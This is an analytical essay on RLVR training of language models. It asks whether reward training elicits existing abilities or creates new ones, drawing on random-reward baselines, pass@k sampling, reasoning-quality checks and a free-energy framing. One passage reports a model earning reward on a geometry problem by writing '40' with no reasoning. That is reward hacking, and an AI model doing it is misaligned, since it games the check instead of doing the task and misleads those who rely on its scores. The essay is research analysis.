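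The absence of a null effect is unsurprising because training lasted only 80 steps and included a penalty for drift. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to show a null effect, even without that penalty. In any case, a null effect of 4 points would amount to only two questions.

In another test, which involved no training, a model with about 1 billion parameters answered 35.4% of GSM8K problems correctly with single answers and 45.8% with a majority vote over several. Letting a checker pick a correct answer whenever there was one raised the score by another 25.0 points. Gao attributes 71% of the combined gain to the checker and describes the other 29% as free. The 25 points measure how often the model produces a correct answer that is not its most common one. That sets a rough upper limit on what better selection could achieve with the same samples,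 but a model trained with true rewards has to find the answer without a checker, so we can infer little about RLVR from these percentages.

### Why the differences do not carry over

Experiments by other groups give better evidence that the differences vary by setting. Under RLOO and REBEL, Oertell and colleagues saw no effect from random rewards, so true minus random equals the total gain. Under GRPO in Shao and colleagues' setup, it was about a quarter of the total gain. The checker can therefore look several times as valuable under one algorithm as under another, when the main change might be in the effect of the random rewards.

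The difference also depends on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with true rewards and 10.2 with random ones, a naive difference of 5.1 points. On AIME 2025, true rewards kept a clear advantage, while the gains from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. The random-reward gain thus fell from two thirds of the true-reward gain to a much smaller share, even though the weights were the same.

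Mao and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2 7B, through its original training and ran reinforcement learning from successive checkpoints, testing on newly generated arithmetic problems. They describe three stages:

- Early in pre-training, neither true nor random rewards achieve much, so T − F, R − F and T − R are all near zero.
- Later in pre-training, true rewards work and random rewards remain weak. The naive difference is then close to the total gain.
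- From the start of mid-training, some random-reward runs also reach high accuracy, and the naive difference can shrink again.

A naive difference near zero therefore has two opposite readings. The model may be too undeveloped for even a perfect checker to help, or so ready that coin flips sometimes do the job. T − R alone cannot separate these, but T − F and R − F can, which is a good reason to report all the accuracies and not only one subtraction. The starting score is not enough either. Two of the checkpoints both started at 3.5%, and their best runs with true rewards ended at 8.5% and 55%. (In these experiments the two trained arms also differed in the strength of an extra loss term, so T − R would not isolate the reward exactly.)

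Mao and colleagues are after a different estimand, which they call reachability. It is the highest expected accuracy that a given checkpoint can attain under a fixed set of allowed training procedures and a fixed budget:

reachability = the maximum, over allowed procedures, of the average accuracy after training

Subtracting F from reachability gives the improvement that was possible with the allowed procedures. If those procedures use no information about correctness, random-reward training is one of them, and R is a lower bound on reachability. A low R then does not mean that the model has no more ability to elicit, because another procedure without an answer key might do better. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority-vote training scored 5.7 points higher than random-reward training.

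The definition averages over training runs before taking the maximum, whereas the paper's headline figures are often from the best single run. In the experiment where a mid-training checkpoint learned from another checkpoint's stored responses, the best of 16 random-reward runs reached 80.0%, while the average was 18.0%. The average is an estimate of R. The best run shows that weights that score 80.0% exist within a few hundred updates of the starting point, but identifying that run required an answer key.

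## Whether a gain that needs the true reward is a new capability

True rewards can beat random ones by a wide margin without giving the model a new capability. A large naive difference suggests that the gain needed information about which answers were right. Whether the frozen model could already produce those answers is a separate question, which can't be settled from the arms' average accuracies. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

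| Did the gain need correctness information? | Could the frozen model already do it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Coin flips make Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python more often |
| Yes | Yes | The checker picks out a correct method that the model seldom uses |
| No | No | Practice without an answer key builds up a method that the model could not produce before |
| Yes | No | The checker guides the model, over many updates, to solutions that no feasible amount of sampling would have found |

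The third combination is the hardest to find. Lin and colleagues probably come closest, with their finding that 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved under majority-vote training, but some of those may already have been solvable with more attempts.

### A correct answer in one sample out of fifty

Suppose a frozen model solves each benchmark question 2% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 98%. Its chance of solving a given question at least once in k samples is 1 − 0.98^k, which is about 92% for k = 128.

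With eight rollouts per question, about 15% of groups contain a correct rollout. If exactly one of the eight is correct, true rewards give it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Training therefore favours the correct solution, which then appears in more groups. If accuracy rises from 2% to 90%, the gain is 88 points.

Coin-flip rewards would encourage correct rollouts no more often than they discouraged them, and majority-vote rewards would reinforce the most common mistake. If random rewards left accuracy at 2%, the naive difference between training with true rewards and training with random ones would be 88 points. Yet the frozen model could already solve 92% of the questions within 128 attempts, so the whole gain could be elicitation that required rewards based on the correct answers.

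Real training does not always amplify such rare solutions. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR can make a model lose the ability to solve questions that it could solve only through repeated sampling. In the example, 85% of groups contain no success at first, so there is rarely a correct answer to reinforce, while updates from other questions keep changing the model.

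A rare success may also be a fluke. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on one problem at a time. Training on a problem that the starting model could solve within eight attempts usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other questions. Training on a problem that it had failed eight times had unpredictable effects, and some of these problems reduced accuracy sharply. In one harmful case, the model earned a reward on a geometry problem by writing "40" in the answer box with no reasoning.

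### Sampling the frozen model hundreds of times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested what frozen models could already do by comparing them with RL-trained versions on pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k samples. Both had the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens, and the frozen models saw no worked examples.

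To reduce noise, they drew n samples for each question, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight samples, one of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 35 ÷ 70 = 0.5. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, between 128 and 1,024. When k equals n, a problem's pass@k is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so each curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

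The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the frozen models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On MinervaMath, a frozen 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two strong RL-trained models started with a lead of nearly 30 points but lost it as k grew.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives percentages.

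| Training steps | Omni-MATH training questions, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 | Omni-MATH test questions, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

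Single-answer accuracy on the training questions more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. This is consistent with training making existing solutions more reliable and losing a few rare ones. But when Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on MATH-500, all six beat the frozen model's pass@256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. There is therefore stronger evidence that RLVR adds little to pass@k at large k than that it substantially lowers it.

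They also listed the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, frozen Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the frozen one solved all but one of those 20.

This test is useful only if it can detect a new ability when there is one. Yue and colleagues provide a check using a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the frozen model's throughout. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion in ability, at least a large one.

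### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing becomes a problem at large k. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives frozen models credit for lucky answers. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as correct only if its answer is right and its chain of thought (CoT) is sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times, and they reported the results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

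The frozen model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because Qwen2.5-32B's training data predates that contest. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the frozen model soon found sound solutions, and it had no advantage on MinervaMath.

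Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward based only on answers can favour sound reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group, the average advantage is about 1.46 for sound responses and −0.36 for unsound ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This proof assumes that the model already produces some sound reasoning for training to select, so it fits elicitation at least as well as the creation of a new ability.

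The benchmark result is harder to explain as elicitation, but it depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some of its verdicts on some of the hardest problems. The judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long, explicit solutions and might favour responses in that style, which an RL-trained model is more likely to produce.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the frozen model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks suggest that luck does not explain most of the frozen model's successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. Coding is a cleaner test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by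 luck, and Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover there. Wen and colleagues, however, cite another group's RL-trained model that kept its lead on newer coding problems.

### Evidence from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case that RLVR extends what a model can solve, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that pass@256 is biased against RLVR. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of solutions and so lower pass@256 on other problems. Most updates in ordinary RLVR go to problems the model has already solved at least once.

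Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH dataset for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A falling pass@256 can hide real gains on individual problems. Some problems that the frozen model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved at least once became unsolvable.

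However, a model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the newly solved problems may have been like this, and a second round of sampling from the frozen model would have solved a few of them too.

The second experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. They updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts, and its pass@256 rose above the frozen model's on difficult benchmarks. Their setup scores a wrong answer as −1, so training presumably still makes those eight failed responses less likely, whereas GRPO would make no update. Pushing probability away from common mistakes could make a model try more of the approaches it already had. The experiment therefore shows that RL can widen coverage, but not where the additional solutions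 came from.

Two other papers find an expansion early in training:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a checkpoint from pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the same checkpoint first learned from example solutions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends the evidence to a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

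A rise in pass@32 is weak evidence of a new ability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.5% to 5%, pass@32 goes from 15% to 81%, even though the frozen model would probably have solved the problem within a few hundred samples. The rise in pass@1024 is stronger evidence, but even *Ring-Zero* attributes it to patterns that had been dormant since pre-training.

On the other side, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models before and after RLVR one token at a time. Where the two differed most, the trained model's first choice was usually already among the frozen model's top candidates, and RLVR rarely promoted a token that had been very unlikely. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in factual recall. RL-trained models had a large lead on three sets of factual questions at up to 64 samples, but the lead narrowed as the number of samples approached 256.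 The paper concludes that RL makes buried facts easier to retrieve and mostly does not add new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors and concludes that RLVR changes the final output distribution without reshaping them.

The token-level result is less decisive than it looks, because a solution made of plausible tokens can still be very improbable as a whole. If a frozen model had a 20% chance of making the right choice at each of 20 critical points, it would make all 20 about once in 10¹⁴ responses. Zhang and colleagues had to use the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per response, to recover most of the gain on AIME. The frozen model may still be able to solve such a problem by another route, but testing this requires sampling whole responses.

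Their mixture of the two models also gained accuracy while losing less variety than the trained model. Its single-attempt accuracy was close to the trained model's, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be a side effect of training that isn't necessary for the gain in accuracy.

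These results favour elicitation as the explanation for most of the gain in models that are already good at mathematics. The case for expansion is stronger early in training and on problems that the starting model almost never solves, but sampling is also least able to distinguish expansion from elicitation in those cases.

### Checkpoints that respond to true rewards only

The same question arises with Mao and colleagues' scan of OLMo-2 7B, in which true rewards began to work before random ones. They use the scan to study reachability, the best average accuracy that the allowed training can give a checkpoint. They chose a representative checkpoint from each of their three stages. For each checkpoint, they made four true-reward runs and eight random-reward runs on arithmetic word problems, each lasting 500 steps.

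After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, when the model was "dormant", true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5. By 3,896 billion tokens it had become "receptive". True rewards added 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, and random rewards added 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens, from mid-training, it counted as "autodidactic", or self-taught, because random rewards now added an average of 26.8 points as well. Four of the eight random-reward runs accounted for most of that gain, ending with accuracies between 59.0% and 77.5%.

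The evidence for the last stage is the weakest. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A model that had become able to teach itself would probably not lose that ability and regain it a few billion tokens later. The first two stages are clearer, though their timing depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, training with true rewards already brought the model to 97.5% on questions that involve looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on the arithmetic. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, reached the receptive stage but went no further at the checkpoints tested.

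The naive difference at the receptive stage is about 75 points, which looks like the clearest case of learning from the checker but could also be the 2% example on a larger scale. If the frozen model had a 2.5% chance on every problem, it would solve 96% of them at least once in 128 attempts, and training with the checker would only have had to find and reinforce those solutions. Mao and colleagues lean toward this reading, as they think the model had acquired the relevant skills by then but had not yet combined them into something it could readily use. Random rewards began to work after only a little further training, which gives this reading some support.

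The starting accuracy of 2.5% can't confirm this, because it was measured with greedy decoding. The model got five of the 200 test problems right, but its chance of solving each of the other 195 by sampling could have been 2% or practically zero. It must have solved some training problems during training, because otherwise the true rewards would have had nothing to reinforce. It could then have learned a procedure from the easier problems and applied it to others that it previously had no realistic chance of solving, which would count as learning.

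Sampling the receptive checkpoint a few hundred times on each test problem and checking the reasoning would help decide between the two. Mao and colleagues leave the effect of random-reward training on pass@k to future work.

Reachability does not settle the question either, because it covers anything the allowed training can achieve, including what the model learns during training. With enough data and budget, even an untrained network could have high reachability. The 79.5-point gain also falls outside the version of reachability that Mao and colleagues probe with random rewards, because that version excludes any procedure that uses the checker.

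### Reweighting what the model can already do

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a general test based on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more reliable, and as creation if it enlarges the set. The limits are needed because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so almost any behaviour would otherwise count as accessible.

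They base the distinction on a formula that resembles free energy in physics, which balances a system's energy against its entropy. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the frozen model. For a response y with frozen probability p(y) and reward R(y), the ideal result is

new probability of y = p(y) × e^(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e⁵, or about 148. A model that was right 2% of the time would then be right 75% of the time. If it had been right once in a million attempts, it would still be right only about 0.015% of the time, and a probability of zero would stay at zero. Coin flips give every response the same average reward, so they leave the ideal distribution unchanged.

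Li and Liu use this picture to describe four situations:

- **Basins:** the model already shows the behaviour regularly, and training makes it steadier.
- **Tails:** the behaviour is rare but turns up with enough sampling. RL can produce large benchmark gains here, which people easily mistake for creation.
- **Barriers:** success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling does not reliably reach it.
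- **Unsupported behaviours:** the model never produces them, so there is nothing for a reward to select.

Their best argument is that a reward can only act on what the model generates. Getting past a barrier requires changing how the model finds candidate solutions, for example by using a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewarding intermediate steps, or adding tools that bring in outside information.

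The formula describes an ideal end point under a drift penalty, but many RLVR experiments, including those of Shao and colleagues, omit that penalty. The boundary of the accessible support also moves with the sampling budget. A solution with a 2% chance appears within eight attempts 15% of the time and within 128 attempts 92% of the time, so two researchers with different budgets could classify the same gain differently. Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the model, decoding method, evaluation method and compute budget, so they say a claim about capability should specify the mechanism behind a gain and not only report the gain.

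Li and Liu also consider the opposing view that RL does create capabilities. The best argument for it is that checking an answer is often much easier than demonstrating how to find it. Given a reliable checker, a model can discover strategies that no person has shown it, as RL systems for board games have done. They agree that this can happen but attribute the result to the whole system, since the reward works together with search or interaction that exposes new solutions.

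That answer may understate what ordinary RLVR can do, because it samples from the updated model at every step. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. Training on easier problems could teach it a method that raises its chance on the hard one to 1%, and training could then reinforce those solutions directly. Each update would only reweight responses that the current model can produce, yet the final model could do something that the frozen one could not do within any realistic budget. That would be creation by Li and Liu's definition, even without search or tools.
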